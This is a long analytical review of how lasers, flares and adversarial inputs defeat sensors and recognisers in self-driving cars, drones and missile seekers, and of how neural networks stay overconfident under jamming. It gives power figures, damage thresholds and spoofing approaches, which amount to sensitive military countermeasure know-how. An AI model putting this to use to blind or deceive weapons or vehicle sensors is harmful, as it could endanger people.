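The design of the network also matters. Wang and colleagues also ran some of their attacks on AVOD and found it very vulnerable through either sensor, and more so through the lidar. They suggest that AVOD's overhead view preserves every shift in a lidar point, while the depth images in their own YOLO versions smooth out some of the shift. Park and colleagues argued that the YOLO versions were assembled from existing parts and were less accurate than a network designed for fusion.

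Training on attacked data was a poor defense. When Wang and colleagues trained the early-fusion version on altered photographs, its accuracy on normal scenes fell from 0.361 to 0.200, and it became easier to deceive through the lidar. Training on attacks against both sensors avoided some of this harm but brought only a small gain. The same kind of training cut the success rate of Park and colleagues' attack, which hides vehicles, from 94% to 63%.

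In the main tests of all three studies, the attackers knew the network's internal values and altered the image file or the scene rather than shining light into a sensor. The experiments are good evidence that one false input can outweigh a correct one inside a fused network, but weak evidence about sensor interference, because a laser aimed at a camera cannot easily reproduce a calculated pattern of pixels.

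### What the 2026 review adds

*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors and recognition software of self-driving cars. Only seven attacked systems that combine sensors, and most of those did not falsify several sensors in a coordinated way. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. Many papers recommend adding sensors as a defence against the attack they describe, but offer no evidence that the combined system would resist it.

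The review also includes a small experiment in which the same false object appears in both the camera and lidar data. The researchers pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene and added a matching cluster of lidar points. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

This is weaker support for a coordinated attack than it seems. The researchers simulated the effect of the lasers and assumed that an attacker could align the two false images in space and time. The review lists their detector, PointPillars, among those that process only lidar data. If the version they used had no camera input, the false points alone would have been enough to deceive it. The review does not report a test of the false points or the pasted picture separately.

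### From cars to military vehicles

The laser attacks on lidar took place at tens of metres, against cars and small robots. A drone flying at 50 metres per second would cross a circle of 50 metres radius in two seconds at most, enough for about 20 scans, while the moving wall in D-SLAMSpoof took five seconds per sweep. A vehicle at 5 kilometres per hour would take over a minute to cross the same circle.

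Laser power probably doesn't limit the range. The beam in the earlier example would be 2 metres wide at 1 kilometre if it kept spreading at the same rate, and its light would still be about 2,500 times as strong as the echo from the wall. But the light would have much less excess strength to reach the receiver from the side, so the laser would probably affect a narrower sector. The laser would also need an unbroken line of sight, and haze and moving air would disturb the beam.

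How hard it is to aim the laser depends on where it stands. A drone that passes to one side moves quickly across the view, while one that flies straight at the laser hardly moves across it. Aiming is therefore easier for a defender beside the likely target. The lidar's own emissions also help the defender locate it, and the tracker in the SLAMSpoof test found its victim with an infrared camera. To draw a false object, the defender would still need to know the sensor's firing pattern, which might require a captured example. Filling the scan with noise requires much less knowledge.

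The larger uncertainty is whether a military system would carry a lidar at all. Published accounts of the Shahed, the V2U and the other Russian weapons taken apart in Ukraine mention satellite receivers, inertial units and cameras, but not lidar. A ground robot that follows a known route at low speed is much more like the vehicles in these experiments than those weapons are. For target recognition, a military system may instead combine an infrared camera with radar, a pair that none of the three fusion studies tested.

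## What does laser light do to an infrared or visible camera and the recogniser behind it?

A laser pointed into a camera saturates part of the image and hides whatever was there. Older infrared missiles have a single detector instead of a camera, and a flickering laser can give them a false direction to the target. Newer missiles form an image, so a laser on the target aircraft may only reveal its position. In laboratory tests, laser light has defeated both conventional template matching and a neural network, but no published experiment appears to have compared the two under the same laser conditions.

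### How the bright patch grows

Software cannot recover a target from saturated pixels, because they are already at their maximum value. The portion of the target that a laser hides therefore depends on how far the bright patch spreads.

Dazzling a camera takes little power because the lens concentrates the light. If the lens opening is 2 millimetres wide and the focused spot is 4 micrometres wide, the light is about 250,000 times as intense at the spot as at the lens. In October 2018 a NATO group put cameras in a cable car in Germany and dazzled them with lasers. Eberle, Kinerk and colleagues report in *NATO SET-249 joint measurement campaign on laser dazzle effects in airborne scenarios* that a few microwatts per square centimetre were enough to dazzle visible-light cameras, including one with a fisheye lens of the kind common on small drones. A 1-watt laser whose beam has spread to a metre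 across still delivers about 127 microwatts per square centimetre.

The saturated patch is much wider than the focused spot, because lenses and windows scatter some of the light sideways. In the NATO trial, a used aircraft canopy in front of a camera substantially changed the pattern. Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, cite a rule that earlier researchers found by measuring infrared cameras:

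width of patch ∝ (laser intensity ÷ saturation level)^(1/3)

The laser must be eight times as strong to double the width of the patch, which quadruples the patch's area.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser*, measured even slower growth. They aimed a pulsed laser at an uncooled thermal camera 50.8 metres away and counted the dazzled pixels.

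| Laser power at the detector | Dazzled pixels | Share of the image | Growth in area | Growth by the cube-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 mW | 10,413 | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0051 mW | 15,271 | 13% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.019 mW | 26,081 | 22% | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.14 mW | 62,527 | 52% | 6 | 24 |

The laser dazzled only six times as many pixels at 118 times the power. The pixel counts contain some error, since at the highest power they exceed the camera's stated 120,000 pixels. In *Laser in-band IR countermeasures and assessment of dazzling effects*, Muller, Bruder and Merlat (2024) also found that an infrared imager did not respond in proportion to the laser. The dazzle weakened as they increased both power and exposure time, which they attribute to the imager switching into a self-protecting mode.

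### When dazzling becomes damage

A camera recovers from dazzle when the laser stops, but not from damage. In an outdoor test at about 2 kilometres, Zheng and colleagues permanently blacked out a quarter of a thermal camera's image, and restarting the camera did not restore it. They put the damage threshold at about 3 joules per square centimetre on the detector, which by their figures a single pulse delivers.

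That threshold does not fit well with their dazzling test. With the spot size they give for that test, one pulse at an average power of 0.4 milliwatts carried about 3 joules per square centimetre. They raised the power to 29 milliwatts, and the camera should have broken long before that. One of the spot sizes may be wrong, so the threshold is at best a rough guide.

### The laser's wavelength and position

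A laser dazzles a camera only if the camera can detect the laser's wavelength. Ordinary video cameras have silicon sensors, which respond to visible light and a little of the near infrared, up to about 1 micrometre. Thermal cameras detect much longer wavelengths, usually 3 to 5 micrometres (mid-wave) or 8 to 12 (long-wave). A blue laser can therefore dazzle a video camera but not a thermal one.

A filter that blocks the laser's wavelength does not always protect the camera. *Non linear laser dazzling* reports that a laser of about 300 milliwatts, at 4.57 micrometres, dazzled a mid-wave camera behind a filter meant to stop it. Powerful light outside the camera's band can also affect the lens. According to Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, strong near-infrared light can first reduce the contrast of a thermal image and then damage the optics. Both effects need far more power than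 ordinary dazzling. Another defence is to divide the incoming light into several wavelength bands, so that a laser in one band leaves the others usable. The NATO group tested cameras of this type in the cable car.

The laser also has to be in the camera's field of view, or close enough to its edge for the light to scatter inside the lens. A laser on the target is in view whenever the camera looks at the target. A laser some distance to the side may fall outside a seeker's narrow field of view in the last seconds of flight.

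### Lasers against drone cameras

Russian forces swept blue laser beams towards a Ukrainian attack drone in the port of Novorossiysk on the night of 22 May 2026, but the drone still hit a warship. According to Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like*, the drone's own footage looks like thermal video, which would explain why a visible laser had no effect. The newsletter adds that the drone could have reached a moored ship from stored coordinates without using its camera, and that fog weakens a laser beam. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how a laser affects a camera that is sensitive to its wavelength. Russian forces appear to have used such lasers in Novorossiysk since at least November 2025, but there is no public count of how often the lasers have worked.

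The US Navy has fitted a laser dazzler called ODIN to eight destroyers. One of them, the USS *Spruance*, fired missiles at Iran in February 2026, but the Navy has not said whether the ship used the laser.

Evidence from small civilian drones is easier to find. The War Zone's *Laser Dazzlers For Defending Tanks Against Marauding Drones Are An Untapped Countermeasure* reports that protesters in Chile brought down a police drone with dozens of laser pointers in 2019. It argues that even a brief loss of the picture can make the operator of a fast drone miss or crash. It also quotes the Australian company EOS, which says its turret-mounted dazzler degraded and destroyed the sensors of typical drones in a test. This is the manufacturer's own claim, and the cases where the laser destroyed the camera provide little evidence about dazzling.

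In *Assessing Laser Dazzling Effects on UAV Cameras and Collision Avoidance*, Goyvaerts, Földes and colleagues (2024) tested commercial drones in the field. They pointed a green laser from a hand-held weapon frame or a manually turned tripod at the drones during surveillance, mock attacks and manoeuvres around obstacles. They concluded that drones were potentially vulnerable, but their summary gives no success rate. The scenarios are still useful because they include automatic collision avoidance, which works without an operator.

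### Missiles with a rotating mask

Early infrared missiles found their targets with a seeker that had a single detector and did not form a picture. A lens focused the target's heat through a spinning mask, called a reticle, onto the detector. The mask had clear and opaque parts, so the detector's signal rose and fell as the mask turned, in a pattern that depended on where the target was. The seeker used this pattern to steer the missile.

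A steady laser on the aircraft would pass through the seeker's mask and only make the aircraft look brighter, but a laser that flickers at a suitable rate adds its own variation to the signal. Because the detector produces only one signal, the seeker cannot separate the laser's flicker from the effect of the mask, and it calculates a false direction. Engineers call this laser jamming, although it is spoofing because the seeker accepts the false signal as the target's. Caplan (2014), in *IR imaging seekers may be very resistant to laser jamming*, says the laser must be 100 to 1,000 times as strong as the target's own signal, a jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) of 20 to 30 dB.

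Many aircraft carry a system for this purpose, called directed infrared countermeasures (DIRCM). Sensors around the aircraft detect an approaching missile, and a small turret tracks it and keeps a modulated laser beam on its seeker. Caplan put the laser's power at a few watts.

*The effectiveness of amplitude modulation on the laser dazzling* (Lewis, Struyve and colleagues, 2022) calls current DIRCM highly effective against the first two generations of seekers, but less so against the third and fourth, which form images. The numbering of generations varies between papers. *Jamming Effectiveness of Mid-infrared Lasers on the Quaternary Cross-shaped Detector* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses "third generation" for a seeker with four detectors arranged in a cross, a design intermediate between single-detector and imaging seekers.

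An imaging seeker has a grid of detectors, like a camera. The preprint of the Zheng study describes how the seeker's software changes its tracking method as the target grows in the picture. The software follows a point at long range, then matches the image with a stored one, then follows the target's centre or overall pattern, and finally tracks a detail of the target. Interference that defeats one method may not work against the next.

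### Flares

A flare is a burning decoy that gives off more infrared light than the target, or has a similar size and shape in the infrared. *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (Westlake, 2021) describes ships' flares, which burn phosphorus-based material for 30 to 60 seconds and produce a hot cloud about as large as the ship. In a tactic called walk-off, the ship launches each flare further away than the last, and the missile turns to each new cloud until the ship is outside its field of view.

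Flares became less effective as seekers improved. Westlake, drawing on earlier studies, gives a success rate of well over 90% against anti-ship missiles until the mid-1990s and 35 to 58% against more recent ones. Adding a DIRCM laser to the flares raises the chance of defeating the missile to 85%, although the laser is not effective alone. These estimates are for ships and probably reflect different circumstances, so the gain from the laser is uncertain. The laser may help by hiding the ship's shape long enough for a flare to become the best target in view.

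### Why a picture may survive the laser

Caplan argued that DIRCM lasers would not stop an imaging seeker. The laser's bright patch usually does not fill the picture, so parts of the aircraft may show around it, and software can track those parts. The brightness also falls off steeply from the centre of the patch, so the seeker can follow the gradient to the centre, where the aircraft is. Homing on the jamming source in this way is known as home-on-jam. The aircraft cannot escape by leaving the picture, because it has to keep its laser on the seeker.

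In the middle of the patch, saturation sets every pixel to the same maximum value, so there is no gradient there. But the centre of a roughly round patch still shows the laser's direction, so Caplan's conclusion does not depend on a visible gradient.

By the cube-root rule, if a 3-watt laser saturates a patch one-fifth as wide as the picture, covering the whole width would take 125 times the power, or 375 watts. Caplan estimated that 100 watts or more would probably be enough to damage the detector, so the laser might break the camera before it saturated the whole picture. The aircraft would need a much larger laser to produce that much power, and Caplan suggested that designers look for other countermeasures, such as making aircraft harder to see.

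The missile's approach also helps the seeker slightly, because the image of the aircraft grows faster than the patch of laser light. At a tenth of the distance, the laser light at the lens is 100 times as strong, so the patch is about 4.6 times as wide, while the image of the aircraft is ten times as wide. Suppose the patch is 1.5 times as wide as the aircraft at 5 kilometres. The aircraft's edges then reappear at about 1.5 kilometres. If the patch starts out four times as wide, they reappear only at about 80 metres, which is too late to help. A seeker that steers for the centre of the patch does not need to see the edges.

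Caplan based the argument on images from earlier experiments and modelled light levels, not on missile firings. Caplan conceded that it is practically impossible to know in advance what software a seeker uses. A seeker without a routine for homing on a bright patch could still lose its target, but a software update could add that routine.

### False shapes instead of a bright patch

In *The disruptive impact of dynamic laser dazzling on template matching algorithms*, Lewis, Borghgraef and Vandewal (2023) accepted that a plain dazzle spot reveals the laser, and proposed deceiving the seeker with false targets instead of trying to hide the aircraft completely. They shone a 4.6-micrometre laser into a thermal camera that detects wavelengths of 3 to 5 micrometres, and projected aircraft silhouettes where the laser spot appeared. They also varied the number of silhouettes and the shape and timing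 of the light.

They measured the effect with template matching, which searches the image for a stored picture of the target, much as the Tomahawk's camera system matches its frames with a stored map. A common score for each position is

N = Σ(G − Ḡ)(S − S̄) ÷ √[Σ(G − Ḡ)² × Σ(S − S̄)²]

G is the brightness of each pixel in the template, S is the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the image, and the bars mark averages. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated patterns score about 0. Subtracting the averages removes an overall change in brightness, but not a bright patch with its own edges.

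Lewis and colleagues called their results promising, and their study is a reasonable answer to Caplan's claim that dazzle must leave a simple spot, but it does not show that a missile would miss. A missile whose seeker follows a false silhouette at the laser's position still flies towards the laser. To make it miss, the false shapes would have to pull its aim away from the aircraft or keep it switching between targets. Projecting a recognisable shape may also be much harder from an aircraft than in a laboratory, because a distant laser looks like a point through the missile's lens.

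Flickering may be easier to achieve from an aircraft. In the 2022 study, Lewis, Struyve and colleagues switched a 4.6-micrometre laser on and off at close to the camera's frame rate and concluded that this could make the dazzle more effective. The bright patch then changes from frame to frame, which should make it harder for a tracker to settle on its centre.

Zheng and colleagues reported the laser powers at which template matching failed. Their program first extracted the edges in the thermal image and then searched for the target using the score N. Matching failed at 0.4 milliwatts when the target was 1.1 metres from the centre of the laser spot, and at 1.5 milliwatts when it was 1.7 metres away. The laser harmed the matching both by hiding the target and by creating many false edges.

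The two failure points fit the cube-root rule well. The second target was 1.55 times as far from the laser spot, so by the rule it should have taken 3.7 times the power to hide, and it took 3.75 times. Some of that agreement may be luck, because each power setting in this range was about four times the one below it. The researchers also chose the scores that counted as failure, 0.467 for the nearer target and 0.542 for the further one, partly by looking at the images. The test therefore supports the idea that a target is easier to hide when it is close to the laser spot, but the exact powers apply only to this camera and program.

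### What a neural network changes

A template-matching program compares the image with one stored pattern. A neural network calculates many small features, such as edges and corners, and combines them in ways it learned from its training images. It may recognise a tail and a wingtip on either side of a bright patch even when the image doesn't match the stored pattern. But the patch also has edges, which may mislead a network that was not trained on dazzled images.

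Training could also help the network use the dazzle as an aim point. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation method of laser jamming effect based on deep learning*, trained versions of the object detector YOLOv5 on 3,020 images of laser interference. The detector marked the dazzled area and graded its severity with more than 80% accuracy. The researchers wanted a tool for measuring how well a laser works, so they did not test whether a network could still find a target. But a network that can locate the dazzled area could supply the position that Caplan expected a seeker to aim for.

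Other parts of a seeker besides the recogniser may also be networks. *Review of intelligent technology in infrared imaging tracking systems* (Yu, Li and Xie, 2025) includes learned methods that even out differences between pixels and fill in dead ones. These methods would process the laser's effects on the image before the recogniser does, and a program trained to repair isolated dead pixels might treat a small saturated area in the same way. Other researchers use networks to restore dazzled images, as in *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024).

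### Stripes that mislead a classifier

Stein and Stern tested a network with real laser light in 2023. Their method uses the rolling shutter in many cheap cameras, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. A very short pulse of light reaches only the rows exposed at that moment, so it appears as a bright horizontal stripe. Each pulse affected 37 rows in their laptop camera, so four pulses would cover about a fifth of a 720-row image.

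The researchers used a program to calculate when the pulses should arrive to cause the largest error in ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The program needed access to the network's internal values. Because the laser and camera were not synchronised, the stripes moved up or down from frame to frame, so the program searched for a pattern that would work in any position. In simulation, four pulses per frame fooled the network 90% of the time on average when the object filled 15% to 90% of the picture.

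The physical test used a coffee mug in a dark room. In 254 trials with four pulses of one microsecond, the network failed to recognise the mug 85% of the time. *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the journal version, reports a success rate of about 98% with pulses longer than 70 microseconds. With the shortest pulses, the laser was on for 0.012% of the time. The researchers calculated that a person standing more than about 5 degrees from the camera's line of sight would not see the laser.

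This is good evidence that a laser can deceive a network without hiding most of the picture. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the mug was the only object in the physical test, the laser stood next to it, and a classifier that names one object per picture is simpler than a tracker that follows a target through a video. The papers report no comparison with randomly timed pulses, so it is unclear how much the calculation helped. A camera that exposes all its rows at once would record the pulses as a bright patch instead of stripes.

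### Networks that separate targets from flares

Researchers have tested neural networks more against flares than against lasers, mostly in simulation. *Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network* (2023) describes a recogniser for air-to-air missiles that learns image features from examples and passes them to a statistical classifier. Its recognition rate on 24,465 simulated images with flares was 94.17%, which was 3.11 percentage points higher than that of an older type of statistical classifier.

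The 94.17% rate appears to include 584 false alarms counted as correct answers. Without them, the rate would be about 91.8%. The older method's rate may contain the same error, so the size of the new recogniser's advantage is uncertain. The new recogniser was least reliable when the missile approached from the side. The aircraft's shape was unclear at long range, and its manoeuvres caused many false alarms at short range.

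A seeker can also separate flares from aircraft by comparing two infrared bands. A flare at 2,000 kelvin emits about 20 times as much at a wavelength of 4 micrometres as at 10, while aircraft skin at 300 kelvin emits about 14 times as much at 10 micrometres as at 4. Luo, Ruan and Li (2026), in *Dual-IRDet*, trained a network to combine images from both bands. It identified 81.8% of targets correctly on simulated images with decoys, 3.3% better than the general-purpose detector YOLOv7. A second band should also help against a laser, since one wavelength would normally saturate only one of the two cameras, but this experiment used only decoys.

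Westlake's work on ships at Cranfield University, funded by the missile maker MBDA, had a similar goal. The poster *Deep Learning Techniques for Missile Seeker Automatic Target Recognition* (2020) said the project aimed to improve seekers significantly in the presence of flares and other countermeasures. The finished thesis concentrated on a preliminary problem, the shortage of infrared training images. Westlake generated 972,000 artificial images of military ships and used them to train YOLOv3, an earlier detector in the YOLO series.

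On a real infrared video with a cluttered background, the improved network reached an F-score of 0.945 out of 1. The F-score combines the share of the network's detections that are correct with the share of ships it finds. This is a strong result for a network trained on artificial images, but it does not measure how the network would handle a countermeasure. The thesis discusses countermeasures as a problem that seekers face, but none of its four technical chapters is about flares or lasers.

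### Learned and conventional trackers under the same interference

The published tests mostly cover one kind of recogniser each. The only one that sets learned features against an older method uses simulated flares.

| Study | Interference | Conventional or older method | Network or learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Real laser, thermal camera | Template matching failed at 0.4 or 1.5 mW | Not tested |
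| Lewis and colleagues | Real laser and projected silhouettes, thermal camera | Template matching disrupted | Not tested |
| Stein and Stern | Real laser pulses, laptop camera | Not tested | ResNet50 wrong in 85% of trials |
| *Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network* | Simulated flares | 91.06% recognised | 94.17% recognised |
| Luo and colleagues | Simulated decoys | Not tested | 81.8% recognised |

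The 0.4 milliwatts that defeated template matching cannot be compared with ResNet50's 85% error rate to rank the two methods, because the experiments were too different. Zheng and colleagues used a long-wave thermal camera and a bright patch that covered much of the picture, while Stein and Stern used a visible-light camera and a few stripes calculated to exploit one particular network.

Many real trackers are also hybrids. *Aircraft tracking in infrared imagery with adaptive learning and interference suppression* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues) describes a widely used type that follows a target by correlation, much like template matching, but may take its image features from a network trained for another task. Comparing only the two extremes would miss such systems.

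Recent conference work has not filled the gap. The programme of SPIE's *High-Power Lasers and Technologies for Optical Countermeasures III* (Madrid, 2025) lists three papers under optical countermeasures. Two measure how well people shoot while a laser dazzles them, and the third is about coding laser pulses. Armed forces and missile makers could run the missing comparison with equipment they already have, and may have done so in secret.

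## Does a neural network show when its input is jammed?

A neural network may lower its confidence score when jamming hides a target, but it may also name the wrong target with near certainty. In tests on satellite and aerial images, many networks kept giving high confidence scores under noise so heavy that they were right less than one time in ten. Software can recognise some jammed images because they differ from the training data. This does not work for false input that looks normal, and an enemy can exploit a weapon that holds its fire whenever its input looks strange.

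### Why a classifier always gives an answer

A classifier divides its confidence among the classes on its list. If the raw outputs for tank, truck and bus are 2, 1 and 0, the confidence scores are 67%, 24% and 9%. An image of pure noise also produces three scores that add up to 100%, and the network has no output for "none of these". An engineer can add a class for that, but the network then needs training examples of it, and no collection covers everything an enemy might transmit.

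Softmax, the usual formula for these scores, depends on the differences between the raw outputs. Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a share of 67%. If all three are five times as large, that share rises to 99%, although the order of the classes stays the same. Anything that scales up the raw outputs therefore raises the network's confidence scores, whether or not the evidence is better.

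### Certainty far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that common networks can become almost certain about input that is nothing like their training data. The proof covers networks built from straight-line steps, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. If someone multiplies every number in the input by a growing factor α, each raw output of such a network eventually follows a straight line:

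output for class *k* = α × sₖ + aₖ

The slope sₖ and the constant aₖ depend on the network and the original input. The gap between the two highest outputs then grows in proportion to α, as in the example with the factor of five, and the top score approaches 100%.

The proof also requires that no two classes respond to the input in exactly the same way, which is almost always true of a trained network, and that the input can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because a pixel has a maximum value.

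The researchers multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the typical factor was 8.1. They then reduced any value above the permitted maximum to that maximum, and the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, about seven-eighths of the values in an image are at the maximum, so it resembles the picture from a heavily dazzled camera.

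Many newer networks include layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such step keeps a network's expected output within a fixed bound, however extreme the input. Their proof is for infinitely wide networks, but small real ones behaved the same way in their tests. Bounded outputs can still give a high confidence score, since even moderate raw outputs of 10, 5 and 0 give 99%.

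### What calibration measures

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on finding people in infrared images from drones, gives the usual test, which is that answers scored 0.8 should be correct eight times out of ten. The table shows results for an invented recogniser that gave 1,000 answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
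|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105. This recogniser is overconfident because its scores are higher than its share of correct answers.

A recogniser's scores can be well calibrated and still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A recogniser that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers get the same score as its right ones. A weapon that should hold its fire when recognition is uncertain needs scores that are lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

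### Noise, blur and missing data

Since 2019, researchers have systematically measured how degraded images affect neural networks. According to *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), that year Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced sets of test images with graded amounts of corruption, and Ovadia and colleagues showed that confidence becomes less reliable when the data change. The early tests used everyday photographs.

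In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on four collections of satellite and aerial images, which are closer to those of a surveillance system. They trained only a final layer to name the type of scene, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Interference | None | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
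|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

The networks' confidence fell much more slowly than their accuracy. The average calibration error was below 0.04 on clean images, but under the heaviest cloud, which covered almost the whole picture, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the network. Almost all of this error was overconfidence. For example, a network that is right 15% of the time with a calibration error of 0.7 would have an average confidence of about 85%.

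Cloud and noise made networks pretrained on satellite images more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs, although the two groups were equally accurate on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite networks' internal features changed less under cloud and noise, which may explain why the final layer's confidence score didn't drop as much. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because the two groups also differ in size and design.

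Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested three newer networks on everyday photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On clean photographs, the networks' confidence scores were too low. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, but its scores were about 9 percentage points too low on average. As the corruption increased, accuracy fell and calibration improved.

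In both studies, degrading the images raised the network's confidence relative to its accuracy. A network that starts out underconfident therefore moves towards good calibration, while one that starts out well calibrated becomes overconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that their results for photographs did not hold for medical images, so results for photographs are a poor guide to how an infrared or radar recogniser will behave.

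Few tests measure how calibration changes with the strength of the interference in decibels. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) measures this for speech. The calibration error was about 0.04 when the speech was stronger than the noise, 0.06 when the noise was 5 to 10 dB stronger than the speech, and 0.11 when the noise was 10 to 15 dB stronger. If a radar recogniser behaved similarly, weak jamming would hardly affect its calibration and strong jamming would make it overconfident, but nobody appears to have published that measurement.

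The closest radar evidence concerns a change of satellite rather than jamming. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained networks on radar images of ships from one satellite, at a resolution of about 20 metres, and tested them on images from another, at about 1.5 metres. One network was right 64.5% of the time, but it called almost everything a cargo ship, so it recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing boats.

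Infrared detectors can also report too little confidence. When a person covers only a few pixels, a detector's box can be on the person but overlap the correct outline too little to pass the usual test. *Correctness Metric Matters* reports that 83.8% of such boxes counted as correct by a measure better suited to tiny targets, as long as no other person was involved. Training that treats these boxes as errors lowers the detector's confidence in good detections.

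### Blank, noisy and realistic false input

Jamming and spoofing can give a network a blank or saturated image, a noisy image that still contains the target, or a false image that looks real. Software needs different evidence to recognise each.

A blank image is the easiest to catch. If every pixel is zero, only the constants stored in the network affect the output, so every such image gets the same answer with the same score. That score may be high or low, but software can catch the image without it by counting the pixels at the minimum or maximum value. A nearly blank image is harder to catch. *Reliability-Consistent Appearance Modeling for RGB-Infrared Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) notes that a confident detection can still be underexposed or almost uniform. The tracker it describes therefore assesses each infrared target by how much the brightness varies within it and how clearly it stands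 out from its surroundings, without relying on the detector's score.

Pure noise is also fairly easy to recognise, at least for a network trained on it. Hein and colleagues' photograph network had an average confidence of 0.83 on noise images, compared with 0.95 on ordinary test photographs. They then trained it to divide its confidence equally among its ten classes when given noise. Its confidence on noise fell to 0.10, the lowest possible, and its accuracy on photographs did not suffer. However, its confidence on photographs of unfamiliar things stayed at 0.76, so training on one kind of strange input does not necessarily help with another.

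When the image is noisy but still contains the target, rejecting it throws away useful information. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a network that identifies aircraft from radar range profiles, which record the strength of the echo at each distance. Every training sample included one to four kinds of simulated jamming. In tests with the same kinds of jamming, the network distinguished between twelve simulated aircraft types with 94% accuracy, compared with 86% for the best earlier network. This is good evidence that a network can identify targets despite jamming that its designers expected, but it does not show how the network would perform against a new kind.

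If a repeater's copy of a radar pulse produces exactly the same numbers as a real echo, no calculation on those numbers can distinguish the two, including a measure of confidence or unfamiliarity. A high confidence score is then the right response to the data, even though the target does not exist. To detect the false echo, the system needs evidence from outside that sensor, such as a camera image showing empty ground where the radar shows a vehicle.

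A false signal is rarely perfect. It may leave traces in the raw signal that later processing removes, and dedicated jamming detectors look for these traces. But a careful attacker can make input that is wrong and only slightly unusual. Zhang and colleagues digitally warped radar images to attack networks that recognised 96% to 99.7% of normal test images. Training one of the networks on altered images reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 63%. Adding random noise to the images or compressing them left the rate at about 79%.

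### Temperature scaling and ensembles

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the network's raw outputs by a number *T* before calculating the scores. With *T* = 5, outputs of 10, 5 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the top score falls from 99% to 67%. Engineers choose *T* using images with known answers, so that the scores match the network's accuracy.

This takes almost no computation, but it uses the same *T* for every image, so it cannot correct for jamming if engineers choose *T* on clean images. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, temperature scaling changed the average calibration error of the satellite networks under grade 3 cloud from 0.400 to 0.403. Hekler and colleagues found that it could make calibration worse. It corrected the newer networks' underconfidence on clean photographs, which had helped offset overconfidence on corrupted ones.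 For one network, the calibration error under the heaviest corruption was 0.034 higher with scaling than without it.

Newer versions of temperature scaling choose *T* separately for different inputs. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that, at every grade of corruption, its version had a lower average error than the methods it was compared with, but every method's error rose steadily as the images got worse.

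An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The system averages their scores, so the result is less confident when they disagree. Lehmann and colleagues combined five final layers in this way. The ensemble helped somewhat under moderate cloud, but it made calibration worse for one network under the heaviest cloud. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also reports that ensembles did not reliably correct the scores on street scenes with added noise, blur or fog. The networks all receive the same jammed image and learned from similar data, so they may make the same mistake. Five complete networks also need about five times as much computing as one, which is a burden for a small drone.

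Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that calculates its own uncertainty. This roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A weapon with this layer would estimate its confidence more accurately when jammed, but less accurately the rest of the time.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

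Another approach is to check whether an image resembles the training data before trusting the network's answer. The simplest method treats a low confidence score as a sign of unfamiliar input, as *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) explains. It fails when the network gives a wrong answer a high score. Other methods use the list of numbers that the network computes internally for each image, and measure how far it is from the lists for the training images.

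Awais and colleagues compared these methods on radar images. They left one type of ship out of the training data, then measured how often an image of that type got a higher uncertainty score than an image of a familiar type. Random scores would do this 50% of the time.

| Method | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence score | 42% | 75% |
| Disagreement when parts of the final layers are switched off at random | 49% | 52% |
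| Distance from the known ship types | 48% | 88% |

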